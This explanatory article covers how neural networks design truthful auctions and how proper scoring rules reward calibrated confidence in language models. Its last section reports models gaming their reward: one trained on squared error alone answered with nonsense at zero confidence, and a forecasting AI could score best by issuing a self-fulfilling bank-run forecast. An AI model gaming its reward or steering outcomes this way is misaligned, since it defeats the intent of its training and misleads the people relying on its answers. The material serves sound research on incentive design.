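With a single item, a designer can focus on who wins, because any monotone allocation rule has payments that make it strategyproof. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, by Mingyu Guo, Jiayuan Liu and Vincent Conitzer (October 2026), uses this fact when bidders' values are correlated.

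The method starts from a rule that isn't truthful. It gives each bidder a score, called the marginal profit, which adapts Myerson's score to take account of what the others' bids reveal. Awarding the item to the highest score would bring in the most revenue. But with correlated values this rule is often not monotone. The method turns this rule into a truthful one in up to four steps:

1. Train a small network, with two hidden layers of 20 nodes, to imitate the rule. It is too small to copy every detail, so it often misses the isolated violations and learns a monotone rule.
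2. Use mixed-integer programs to look for a bidder who wins with one bid and loses with a higher one while the others' bids stay the same.
3. If the programs find such cases, continue training with a heavy penalty on them.
4. If violations still remain, repair the outcome each time the auction runs.

The programs in step 2 vary everyone's bids at once. If they find no violation, the rule is monotone over the whole range of bids, whereas each of Curry and colleagues' certificates covers a single profile. The check is also easier because it compares only who wins, so the programs don't have to multiply values by probabilities. With n bidders it takes n² programs, one for each bidder and each way that bidder can lose, either to one of the n − 1 others or because the item stays unsold.

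Suppose Ben bids 5. The network would give the painting to Anna if she bids between 6 and 7, to Ben if she bids between 7 and 7.50, and to Anna again if she bids above 7.50. The repair finds the highest bid at which Anna would lose, 7.50, and makes that her minimum price. The painting now stays unsold if she bids 6.50, and she pays at least 7.50 if she bids 8. As in GemNet, the repair only raises a price that the bidder's own bid can't affect. A final step may raise the price further if that increases average revenue, given the others' bids.

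Guo and colleagues tested the method on 65 correlated distributions: 40 random, 7 from magic squares, 12 designed to be difficult, 3 from market data and 3 with smooth formulas. Finding the best auction for correlated bidders is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers measured revenue against what the original rule would earn if everyone were honest. No strategyproof auction can earn more than that, and usually none can earn as much.

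Across the 17 two-bidder distributions in the main table, average revenue was 0.26% below this upper bound. The gap was 4.2% for a second-price auction with the best reserve and 2.7% for an exactly strategyproof version of RegretNet. To make that version, Guo and colleagues discarded RegretNet's payment network after training, verified that the allocation was monotone and computed new payments by Myerson's rule. So a RegretNet for one item can be made exactly truthful if its allocation network is small enough to verify and is found to be monotone.

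The comparison with RegretNet is somewhat uneven because the new method uses the exact distribution of values, while RegretNet learns from samples. Both were trained for 20,000 steps. With five bidders, the gap was 0.87% for the new method and 2.8% for the verified RegretNet, which did worse than the second-price auction (2.4%). On the market data, the new method's average gap was 2.0%, compared with 22% for the second-price auction, but the eBay distribution is based on only 13 auctions.

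Most distributions didn't need the last two steps. With two bidders, a single training run gave a monotone rule for all but two distributions, which an optimiser had constructed to make the original rule misleading. With three to five bidders, at least six out of ten runs gave a monotone rule. Guo and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of the two exceptions. On one, the best network that was monotone without repair earned 0.452, while the best repaired network earned 0.463, close to the upper bound of 0.468.

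The method also works for several identical items if each bidder wants only one, with an average gap of 0.67%. It doesn't extend to auctions of different items, where monotonicity in a single bid doesn't guarantee truthfulness. Network size also limits the method. Verifying each of the five-bidder RegretNets, which had two hidden layers of 50 nodes, took 21 to 100 minutes.

### Discounts for a single bidder

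Economists and computer scientists have also looked for ways to turn any nearly truthful mechanism into an exactly truthful one. With one bidder this is easy. *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* (2018) describes a method it credits to Nisan, whose work ALGnet's loss also draws on. Let ε now be the most the bidder can gain by lying. The seller lists every outcome the mechanism can produce, along with its price, reduces each price by a fraction √ε, and lets the bidder choose from the list.

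The result is a menu, so it is truthful. The bidder may now switch to a much cheaper entry that it likes almost as much, which would lower revenue. The discount limits this because it is larger on expensive entries. Switching from a price of p to a lower price of q gives up √ε · (p − q) in discount, and before the discount the bidder could gain at most ε by switching, so it will switch only if p − q is at most √ε. If revenue is 0.55 and ε is 0.0001, the new menu earns at least 0.99 × 0.54, or about 0.535.

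A seller could try the same with a RegretNet for two bidders. With Ben's bid fixed, the outcomes Anna could obtain form a menu, and the seller could discount its prices and let her choose. But Ben would choose from his own menu at the same time, and both might choose the painting.

### Exactly truthful on average

Transformations for several bidders avoid collisions by guaranteeing only *Bayesian incentive compatibility* (BIC), the weaker kind of truthfulness that Myerson used, in which honesty is best on average if the others are honest. A mechanism is ε-BIC if no bidder, whatever its own value, can gain more than ε on average by lying. With one bidder, BIC and strategyproofness are the same because there are no other bidders to average over, as *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (2019) notes.

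*An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2020) builds on replica-surrogate matching, which keeps the original auction but changes the bids that go into it. For Anna, the technique draws a group of values from the distribution of her values and adds her report to the group. It then draws a second group from the same distribution to serve as possible bids. It matches the two groups to maximize total utility in the original auction, averaged over the other bidders' values. The auction then uses the bid matched to Anna's report as her bid.

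The matching chooses a substitute bid that works well for Anna, so she doesn't have to look for a profitable misreport herself. An extra payment ensures that she can't gain by misreporting to the matching. On average, the change makes no difference to the other bidders, because Anna's substitute bids follow the same distribution as her honest ones. The new auction is feasible because the original is feasible for any bids.

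The matching needs exact averages, which take exponential time to compute. Estimating them from samples isn't good enough, because even a tiny error can create a reason to lie. Cai and colleagues use an algorithm that makes random choices with exactly the right probabilities using only samples. If values lie between 0 and 1, revenue falls by at most a constant times n√ε.

In *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss*, Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020) instead draw a graph of the values a bidder might have. An arrow runs from one value to another if a bidder with the first value would like the second value's outcome at least as much as its own. If some arrows form a loop and at least one of these preferences is strict, the method gives each value in the loop the outcome of the next. Once no such loops remain, it lowers payments until a bidder has no reason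 to lie, whatever its value. The total value that bidders receive never falls.

The revenue loss is at most ε times the number of possible values for each bidder, summed over the bidders. This bound can be weak. With 100 levels for each of two items, a bidder has 10,000 possible pairs of values, so an ε of 0.001 allows a loss of 10 per bidder, even though the two items together are worth at most 2.

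This method can also start from average regret if bidders' values are independent and every possible value is equally likely. For other distributions, Conitzer and colleagues prove that no transformation can always preserve the bidders' total value and keep the revenue loss negligible.

None of this makes an auction strategyproof, because a bidder who knew the others' bids could still gain by lying, even if honesty is best on average. For example, a first-price auction in which the seller halves each reported value to get the bid is exactly BIC when there are two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose Anna's value is 0.80 and Ben's is 0.50. If both are honest, Anna wins and pays 0.40, for a gain of 0.40. If she knew Ben's value, she could report 0.51 and pay only 0.255, for a gain of 0.545. A transformation designed only to achieve BIC need not change this auction.

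Liu, Liu and Wang note a revenue gap between BIC and strategyproof auctions of several items, so even a better transformation could not make every BIC auction strategyproof with only a negligible loss of revenue.

### From small regret to none

Average regret is a more promising starting point because it is zero only if an auction is strategyproof almost everywhere. But Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no way to turn small average regret into exact strategyproofness, and the general question still appears to be open.

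A seller can always extract menus from a trained RegretNet and raise the prices until bidders' choices no longer conflict, because at high enough prices nobody buys anything. But no known theorem limits how much revenue the seller would lose this way when average regret is small.

Measured regret may also be a poor guide to how much repair an auction needs. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (2026) points out that an auction with large gains from lying can become exactly strategyproof after a change to one price. An auction may also offer each bidder only a tiny gain from lying and still be very different from any monotone rule.

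Other recent work verifies candidate rules instead of converting them. Rogowski and Dziubiński (2026), in *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs*, study how to choose a site for a facility when people report their own locations and want it nearby. Their rules choose randomly among simple rules, such as building at a particular person's location, with probabilities that vary linearly with the reports inside each of many regions. Because of this structure, exact arithmetic can either prove that a rule is strategyproof for every possible report or find a misreport that benefits the person making it, without a grid or safety margins.

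For three people on a circle, the search produced a verified rule whose expected total distance is at most 1.108 times the minimum. Rogowski and Dziubiński also prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 1.059. The verifier can show where a candidate rule fails, but it doesn't repair the rule.

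## How much revenue does exact truthfulness cost?

With two bidders, two items and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cost is at most about 1.6%. No strategyproof auction can earn more than the computed ceiling of 0.892 there, and GemNet earns 0.878. Wang and colleagues compared it with other auctions in this setting and in larger ones:

| Auction | 2 bidders, 2 items | 2 bidders, 5 items | 3 bidders, 3 items | 3 bidders, 5 items |
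|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price for each item (VCG) | 0.667 | 1.667 | 1.499 | 2.500 |
| Myerson's auction for each item | 0.833 | 2.083 | 1.592 | 2.657 |
| AMenuNet | 0.863 | 2.277 | 1.632 | 2.801 |
| GemNet | 0.878 | 2.310 | 1.675 | 3.124 |
| RegretNet or RegretFormer | 0.908 | 2.437 | 1.681 | 2.651 |
| Measured violation in the row above | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0018 | 0.0110 |

For the smallest auction, the GemNet paper reports revenue of 0.8979 in its text but 0.878 in its table. The table is more likely to be right, because 0.8979 is above the ceiling.

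The penalty-trained row shows whichever of RegretNet and RegretFormer did better. Its revenue of 0.908 is also above the ceiling, so the gap between it and GemNet's 0.878 overstates the cost of exact truthfulness. At least 0.016 of that gap is revenue that no strategyproof auction could earn. The original RegretNet, which had much lower regret than RegretFormer, earned the same 0.878 as GemNet.

With three bidders and five items, the penalty-trained network earned less than GemNet and slightly less than selling each item separately, despite having the largest violation in the table, so its training evidently went badly. But GemNet's revenue of 3.124 is also surprisingly high. A seller with ten items could split them into two groups of five and run this auction on each, which would be strategyproof for additive bidders and earn 6.25. With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer earned only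 6.12, even with some regret allowed, and AMenuNet earned 5.59. The smaller auctions are better evidence until someone repeats the five-item experiment.

### Where a truthful network loses revenue

A network that is truthful by construction can earn less revenue than the best strategyproof auction for four reasons. The family of auctions it can represent may not include the best one. Its menu, or the network that computes the menu, may be too small. Training may settle on poor parameters. A repair step may add safety margins that prevent some sales. A revenue figure combines all four effects, so it is easy to attribute a shortfall to the wrong one.

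AMenuNet, which can only produce affine maximizers, earned 1.7% less than GemNet with two bidders and two items. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to this restriction. When they fixed one bidder's values at 0 and 0.6, AMenuNet sold the other bidder nothing over a range of that bidder's values where GemNet sold an item.

In Yao's case with values of 3 or 7, AMenuNet earns 10.285, 19% less than the optimum of 12.740. This gap is weaker evidence against affine maximizers than its size suggests, because the optimal auction is very simple. Each value is 7 with probability 0.7, so at least one of the two bidders values a given item at 7 with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Offering each item separately at a price of 7 therefore earns 2 × 0.91 × 7 = 12.74.

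An affine maximizer can do exactly this with nine outcomes. It gives both bidders a weight of 1, adds a boost of 7 for each item that stays unsold, and breaks ties in favour of a sale. AMenuNet's family of auctions therefore includes an optimal one, and its list has room for the nine outcomes, so the 19% loss comes from training.

Other comparisons also suggest that training difficulty limits revenue. When Duan and colleagues replaced AMenuNet's transformer with an ordinary four-layer network, revenue with three bidders and ten items fell from 5.590 to 5.026, less than selling the items separately earns. The test included no public information to distinguish one auction from another, so each network only had to produce a single fixed list of outcomes, weights and boosts. Either network could in principle produce the same list, but the transformer was easier to train.

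Duan and colleagues also tested AMenuNet on two cases with one bidder, two items and a known optimum. It earned 9.622 out of 9.781 in one, a loss of 1.6%, and 0.1701 out of 0.1706 in the other, a loss of 0.3%. With one bidder, an affine maximizer can reproduce any finite menu, so these losses can't come from the restriction to affine maximizers unless the optimum needs an infinite menu.

Nobody has cleanly measured how much revenue the restriction to affine maximizers costs. A clean measurement would require a case where the optimal mechanism is known and is not an affine maximizer, and a search that reliably finds the best affine maximizer.

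### How long does the menu have to be?

Economists have studied the effect of menu length on revenue mostly for a single additive buyer. Menu length is the number of entries, excluding the free option of taking nothing. A menu with one entry can earn no more than selling all the items as a bundle at the best price, and a menu without lotteries has at most 2ⁿ − 1 entries for n items.

Hart and Nisan (2013), in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods*, prove that when a buyer's values for two items can be correlated, no fixed menu length guarantees any positive share of the optimal revenue. For example, under some distribution of values, every menu with a million entries earns less than 1% of the optimum. A long menu earns more because it can separate many types of buyer and charge each a different price.

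Even when all values in their examples are between 0 and 1, a fine enough menu gets close to the optimal revenue in absolute terms, but not necessarily as a share of it. Rounding an infinite menu to a finite grid might lose 0.001 in revenue, which is negligible if the optimum is 0.5 but could be almost everything if the optimum is 0.00101. The theorem is therefore a reason not to rely on a fixed menu for every possible distribution, but it doesn't mean that RochetNet needs a huge menu for the distributions in its tests.

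Independent values are much less demanding. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan (2016), in *The Menu-Size Complexity of Revenue Approximation*, prove the following. For every number of items n and every ε > 0, there is a finite number C(n, ε) such that, for any n independent distributions of non-negative values, some menu with at most C(n, ε) entries earns at least a share 1 − ε of the optimal revenue. They also show that

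C(n, ε) ≤ (n/ε)^O(n)

where O(n) stands for at most a constant times n. If that constant were 1, getting within 1% of the optimum would take at most 40,000 entries for two items, while getting within 10% for ten items could take up to 10²⁰.

The proof uses independence to handle values that may be unbounded. Two independent values are rarely extremely high at once, so the seller loses little revenue by ignoring those cases. The rest of the proof simplifies the menu for buyers with at most one extreme value. Correlated values can be extreme together often enough that ignoring those cases would lose significant revenue.

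Babaioff and colleagues show that the number of entries needed to guarantee all but 1/n of the optimal revenue grows at least exponentially with n. Polynomially many entries are enough to guarantee a constant share, close to 1/6. It is not known whether polynomially many are also enough to come within, say, 1% of the optimum for every n, and Babaioff and his two colleagues hold opposing conjectures about this.

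These theorems describe the worst distributions. Typical distributions can be far easier, as RochetNet's 59 active entries suggest, but TEDI's test with ten goods shows that a finite list can be too short in practice.

### Training and safety margins

A longer menu can also make training easier. Hertrich and colleagues prove that once RochetNet's menu has at least (2/ε)^(4n) entries for n items, a continuous path connects any two menus, and revenue along it never falls more than ε below that of the worse menu. This holds for every distribution of values, without the earlier assumption that buyers nearly always choose from a small part of each menu. But for two items and an ε of 0.01, the theorem requires 200⁸, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸, entries. It supports the advice to try a larger menu when training gets stuck, but it can't be used to choose a practical menu size.

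Revenue calculated with the softmax used in training also differs slightly from the revenue of the finished auction. Hertrich and colleagues show that this difference shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the softmax's sharpness, provided no small range of values is too likely. But a sharper softmax also makes the objective less smooth and harder to optimise.

The last source of lost revenue is a safety margin like GemNet's. Suppose, for example, that Anna and Ben are bidding on a single painting and their values for it are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best auction charges the winner the rival's bid or 1/2, whichever is higher, and earns 5/12 on average, about 0.417.

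Suppose the seller adds a margin s to the rival's bid. Anna can buy at the higher of 1/2 and Ben's bid plus s, and Ben's price follows the same rule. They never both buy, but sometimes neither does, for example when their values are 0.800 and 0.805 and s is 0.01. The winner pays a little more in the other cases, but this makes up for only part of the revenue lost from missed sales. Expected revenue falls to 5/12 − s/2, so a margin of 0.01 costs 0.005, or 1.2%.

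A finer grid needs smaller margins but more computation. With two bidders and two items, halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of programs in the repair, and each program covers four times as many values for Anna. Wang and colleagues' shortcut of allowing only price rises loses very little revenue. In one auction with three bidders and two items, also allowing price cuts raised revenue from 5.0207 to 5.0271.

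### When revenue is too high

A feasible, individually rational network that earns more than the strategyproof optimum can't be strategyproof. Curry and colleagues trained a network for one bidder and two items that earned 0.593, above the optimum of about 0.55, and they attribute the excess to imperfect strategyproofness. With 3,000 test profiles, the sampling error is about 0.007, far too small to explain the difference.

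The excess revenue also implies a minimum regret. Nisan's result for one bidder implies that (√P − √R)² can't exceed the optimum, where P is revenue and R is average regret. Here P is 0.593 and the optimum is 0.55, so R must be at least (√0.593 − √0.55)², or about 0.0008. The certified regret was 0.019, more than twenty times as high. The revenue test therefore proves that a violation exists but can greatly understate its size.

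For one item, Myerson's theory also gives the exact optimal revenue with several bidders. For three bidders with values up to 8, Wang and colleagues report an optimum of 2.368. GemNet earned 2.346, about 0.9% less than the optimum, while the penalty-trained network earned 2.531, about 6.9% more. The excess of 0.163 is about twenty times the measured violation of 0.0078. The search may have missed some of the violation, but even a correctly measured violation can raise revenue by much more than its size.

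### What a small violation can buy

In *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balseiro, Besbes and Castro (2021) calculate how much more a seller can earn when selling one item to one buyer if the buyer is allowed to gain up to ε by lying. This limit applies whatever the buyer's value for the item, so ε bounds the worst-case regret, whereas RegretNet's penalty uses average regret. They assume the buyer reports truthfully as long as no lie would gain them more than ε.

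The answer depends on how quickly revenue falls when the seller moves away from the best fixed price. Write R(p) for expected revenue at price p, and p* for the best price. The number α describes the shape of the curve near its peak:

R(p*) − R(p) ≈ constant × |p − p*|^α

If the buyer's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then R(p) = p(1 − p), the best price is 1/2, and the loss from charging p instead is exactly (p − 1/2)². So α is 2, as it is for most smooth distributions. The revenue curve has a sharp peak when α is close to 1 and a nearly flat top when α is large.

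Balseiro and colleagues prove that the extra revenue is at most of order

ε^(α/(2α − 1))

apart from a factor of log(1/ε), which they suspect is unnecessary. The proof assumes that values have an upper limit, that their density is reasonably well behaved and that the revenue curve has a single peak. They also construct auctions that reach this order, so the bound is tight up to the logarithm. In the smooth case the gain is of order ε^(2/3), which is much larger than ε when ε is small. The older general bound, from Nisan's argument, was of order ε^(1/2).

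The seller needs lotteries to get this much. Without them, the best auction charges buyers their own bid if it falls between two thresholds ε apart, and the upper threshold if they bid more. Some online advertising platforms have used such auctions, with "hard" and "soft" price floors. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.001 and the thresholds are 0.500 and 0.501. A buyer with a value of 0.8 pays 0.501 and could save 0.001 by reporting 0.500. The seller gains only about 0.0005 per buyer on average, because half of all buyers pay 0.001 more.

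A scheme simpler than the one in the paper shows why lotteries help. The seller asks for the buyer's value and draws a price at random from a range of width W, say from 0.42 to 0.58. The buyer buys the item at that price if the reported value is at least as high. Reporting the true value is still the buyer's best choice. A buyer with a value inside the range who understates it by d misses a worthwhile purchase with probability d/W and loses d/2 on average when that happens, so the expected loss from lying is d²/(2W).

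The seller can now add a surcharge that rises with the report at a rate g. A buyer who understates by d saves gd in surcharge, for a net gain of gd − d²/(2W). This gain is at most g²W/2, so setting g = √(2ε/W) keeps it within ε. Over the whole range, the surcharge grows to √(2εW), or 0.018. It must start slightly above the bottom of the range so that no honest buyer loses on average, which reduces the total to 0.017.

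Every buyer with a value above 0.58 therefore pays 0.017 more on average, although it could gain no more than 0.001 by lying. A large lie would avoid more of the surcharge but reduce the buyer's chance of getting the item too much to be worthwhile. Using random prices costs the seller 0.0021 and the surcharge brings in 0.0084, for a net gain of about 0.0062, which is about twelve times the gain without lotteries.

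This also explains the exponent. A wider price range allows a larger surcharge, of order √(εW), but loses revenue of order W^α because prices are further from p*. The surcharge and the loss balance when W is of order ε^(1/(2α − 1)), which makes the gain of order ε^(α/(2α − 1)). The flatter the peak, the less revenue the seller loses by varying the price and the more it can gain from a small violation.

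The seller gets this revenue only if the buyer passes up its small gain from lying. If the buyer always chooses its best report, then by the revelation principle the outcome matches that of some strategyproof auction, which can't earn more than the original 0.25. With the two thresholds above, for example, every buyer with a value of at least 0.500 would report 0.500, and the extra revenue would disappear.

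### Why a fixed penalty leaves some violation

A short calculation illustrates what Balseiro and colleagues' result implies for penalties, which they don't study. Suppose training maximises revenue minus λε, where ε is the size of the violation and λ is a fixed penalty weight, and consider two possible relationships between violation and extra revenue.

If a violation of ε raises revenue by aε, the objective changes by (a − λ)ε. Any penalty weight λ above a makes every violation a net loss, so the best choice is ε = 0. A finite penalty then works as well as a hard constraint.

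If the extra revenue is ε^(2/3), the objective changes by

ε^(2/3) − λε

The first unit of violation is now extremely profitable, because the slope of ε^(2/3) is infinite at zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives (2/3)ε^(−1/3) = λ, so the best violation is

ε = (2/(3λ))³

The violation is positive for every finite λ. At λ = 10, it is about 0.0003 and raises revenue by about 0.0044. Making λ ten times larger cuts the violation a thousandfold, to about 0.0000003.

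The conclusion also holds for a penalty on average regret, as in RegretNet, at least with one bidder and a smooth revenue curve. Average regret can't exceed worst-case regret, so the lottery scheme above incurs an average penalty of at most λε, and its extra revenue exceeds that penalty when ε is small enough. Adding RegretNet's squared term doesn't change this, because near zero it is smaller than the linear term. With fixed weights, a perfectly trained network that can represent such schemes would therefore still let the bidder gain something by lying. RegretNet instead raises its multipliers for as long as its search finds regret.

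A penalty can still make the optimum exactly truthful if it is steep enough near zero regret. ALGnet's loss is −(√P − √R) + R, where P is revenue and R is regret. For one bidder, Nisan's result implies that √P − √R is never more than the square root of the best strategyproof revenue. An optimal strategyproof auction reaches that limit with R = 0, and any auction with positive regret has a higher loss, so the minimum is exactly truthful even though the network's architecture doesn't enforce truthfulness. This guarantee holds only if training reaches the minimum and R is the true regret.

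## Can a training objective make honest reports the best reports?

In the auctions, a network set the rules and bidders might lie. In AI training, the reward sets the rules. A language model may overstate its confidence in an answer, and the people whose ratings train it may exaggerate to steer it. A simple reward formula can make honesty the model's best choice. Making honesty the raters' best choice is much harder, and usually either lowers performance or costs money.

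### Paying for a forecast

Suppose a model answers a question and states a confidence q, its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. A common reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on q, so the model gains nothing by stating a low q when it guesses.

A *scoring rule* grades a forecast against what then happens. It is *proper* if a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting its true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the squared error (q − c)², where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 at a stated confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 at a stated confidence of 1.

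Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes the chance is p. A rule is proper exactly when G is convex and a forecaster with belief p who reports q expects

G(q) + G′(q) · (p − q)

This is the formula that made RochetNet's menus truthful, with a probability in place of the bidder's values. A false report never earns more than G(p), for the same reason as in RochetNet.

Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, prove one theorem that covers both menus and scoring rules. It applies whenever the payoff from each report is a linear function of the private information, plus a constant. For a menu, the slope of the convex function is the chance of getting an item, and for a forecast, it is the difference between a report's payoff if the event happens and its payoff if it doesn't.

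Frongillo and Kash show that no scoring rule can make it optimal to report the smallest range that contains, say, 90% of the probability.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models on the reward

c − (q − c)²

A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². Stating a confidence of q is therefore like paying q² for 2q tickets that each pay 1 if the answer is right. With chance p of being right, the expected reward is

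2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

Honesty is the best choice, and it earns p². The table shows the expected reward for two possible answers to the same question:

| Stated confidence | Answer with a 30% chance | Answer with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Because p² rises with p, the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A proper scoring rule doesn't ensure this by itself. With the squared error alone, an honest model's expected score is −p(1 − p), which is highest when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model can therefore easily get a perfect score by answering with nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, it did this, and its accuracy fell to zero.

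Adding 1 for a right answer fixes the problem for the squared error but not for every proper rule. The logarithmic score pays ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With the bonus, an honest model expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is 0 and about −0.31 when p is 0.3, so an answer that is sure to be wrong scores higher than one with a 30% chance of being right. Deliberate nonsense scores higher than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

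Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward must give a right answer at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence. Their own reward meets this condition, since a right answer at stated confidence q always earns 2q more than a wrong one. The logarithmic score plus the bonus does not, because at a stated confidence of 10% a right answer earns −1.30 and a wrong one earns −0.11.

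*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to rewards whose bonus for being right varies with the stated confidence. The designer has to check only confidences close to 0, because higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. The check also limits how heavily the designer can penalise miscalibration. If the squared error counts double, an honest model's expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative when its chance p of being right is below 50%, so a nonsense answer again earns a higher reward. A heavier penalty can therefore make the model answer wrongly on purpose, whereas in the auctions it reduced revenue but pushed towards truthfulness.

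Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a quiz with a threshold t, in which a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If t is 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%. They prove that every reward of the kind they study is a weighted combination of such quizzes with different thresholds, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. In the reward used by Damani and colleagues, threshold t has weight 2(1 − t). Stating a confidence of 0.6 amounts to answering in every quiz with a threshold below 0.6 and abstaining in the rest. A model that understates its confidence therefore abstains in some quizzes where answering would raise its expected score, and one that overstates it answers in some where answering would lower it.

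The choice of weights lets a designer penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. For example, one scheme gives a model that reports probability q a score of q if its answer is right and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is 0.6, reporting 0.8 instead lowers the model's expected score by 0.077, while reporting 0.4 lowers it by 0.038. Under squared error, the expected penalty rises by 0.04 in both cases.

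### What training achieved

The theorem identifies the best behaviour under the reward, but training may not reach it. Damani and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions that require combining two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence:

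| Reward | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
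| Correctness and logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

Adding the squared error to the reward reduced calibration error on the trained task from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. Little of this reduction in calibration error came from prompting the model to discuss its uncertainty, since the same prompt lowered the correctness-only model's error only to 0.34. On mathematics problems, the new reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost the same accuracy.

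The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks, where the calibration error was still large at 0.21. It also varied between models. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the error on the trained task fell from 0.36 to 0.23. Honest reporting was optimal under the reward for that model too, so the remaining error is a failure of training rather than of the reward.

In theory, the logarithmic score can lead to deliberate nonsense. It didn't in this experiment, but it did in a toy task designed to leave the model unsure. The model saw at most five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. Under the logarithmic score, it almost always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Under the squared error, it made real predictions and was right 34% of the time. Damani and colleagues concluded that such behaviour depends on the data and the model's size. Tan and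 colleagues have since found the behaviour in practical datasets, where models trained on flawed rewards gave up on some questions but not others.

More recent work keeps the basic design. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a distribution of possible answers.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

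All these guarantees assume that stating a forecast doesn't affect what happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to 1956. The assumption is reasonable for a mathematics problem, whose solution doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but it fails for a public forecast that people act on.

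Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run. The higher the forecast, the more readers withdraw their money. In their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each come true once published. Applying the squared error to it gives:

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run after the forecast | Expected squared error |
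|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is 100%. It is dishonest because the forecaster knows that issuing it makes the chance of a run 94.6%. An honest forecast of 10% would probably have prevented a run.

The convexity of G, the expected score for an honest report, makes honesty optimal when an event's chance is fixed. It also gives a forecaster who can influence the event a reason to make it more predictable. For the squared error, G is highest when the chance is 0 or 1. A model answering questions also influences its own success, through the answer it picks, but Damani and colleagues' reward rises only as the answer becomes more likely to be right, which is the influence the designer wants. In the case of a bank run, a proper rule that treats both outcomes alike would reward a forecaster as much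 for causing the run as for preventing it.

Some exaggeration remains even when influence is slight. Suppose that raising the forecast by one point raises the true chance by α points. Under the squared error, the best forecast between 0 and 1 then satisfies

forecast − true chance = α · (forecast − 1/2)

If α is 0.1, a forecaster who says 90% knows that the true chance is 86%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases in which the best-scoring forecast isn't honest, even when exactly one honest forecast exists. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) had already shown that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a class of rules that avoids this within a specific model.

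For yes-or-no forecasts, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Their solution makes G rise exponentially, so that the slope of G changes quickly relative to its size. However, the penalty for a misreport then varies greatly with the probability. If α is at most 0.5, keeping the error within one percentage point requires a slope that grows like e^(50p). A misreport near 2/3 is then penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as an equal misreport near 1/2, and training would give a model little incentive to be accurate at the lower end. They prove that penalties vary exponentially under every rule that achieves such accuracy. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

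Developers can also change the training procedure by holding the outcome distribution fixed while updating the forecast, then observing the new distribution and repeating. The training no longer rewards the forecaster for influencing the outcome, and under suitable conditions it settles on an honest forecast, but the starting forecast determines which one. In the bank example, a starting forecast below 60% leads to 10% and one above 60% leads to 90%. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a set of values as the answer, so that the forecaster doesn't choose between self-fulfilling prophecies, but notes that proper scoring rules have difficulty eliciting sets.

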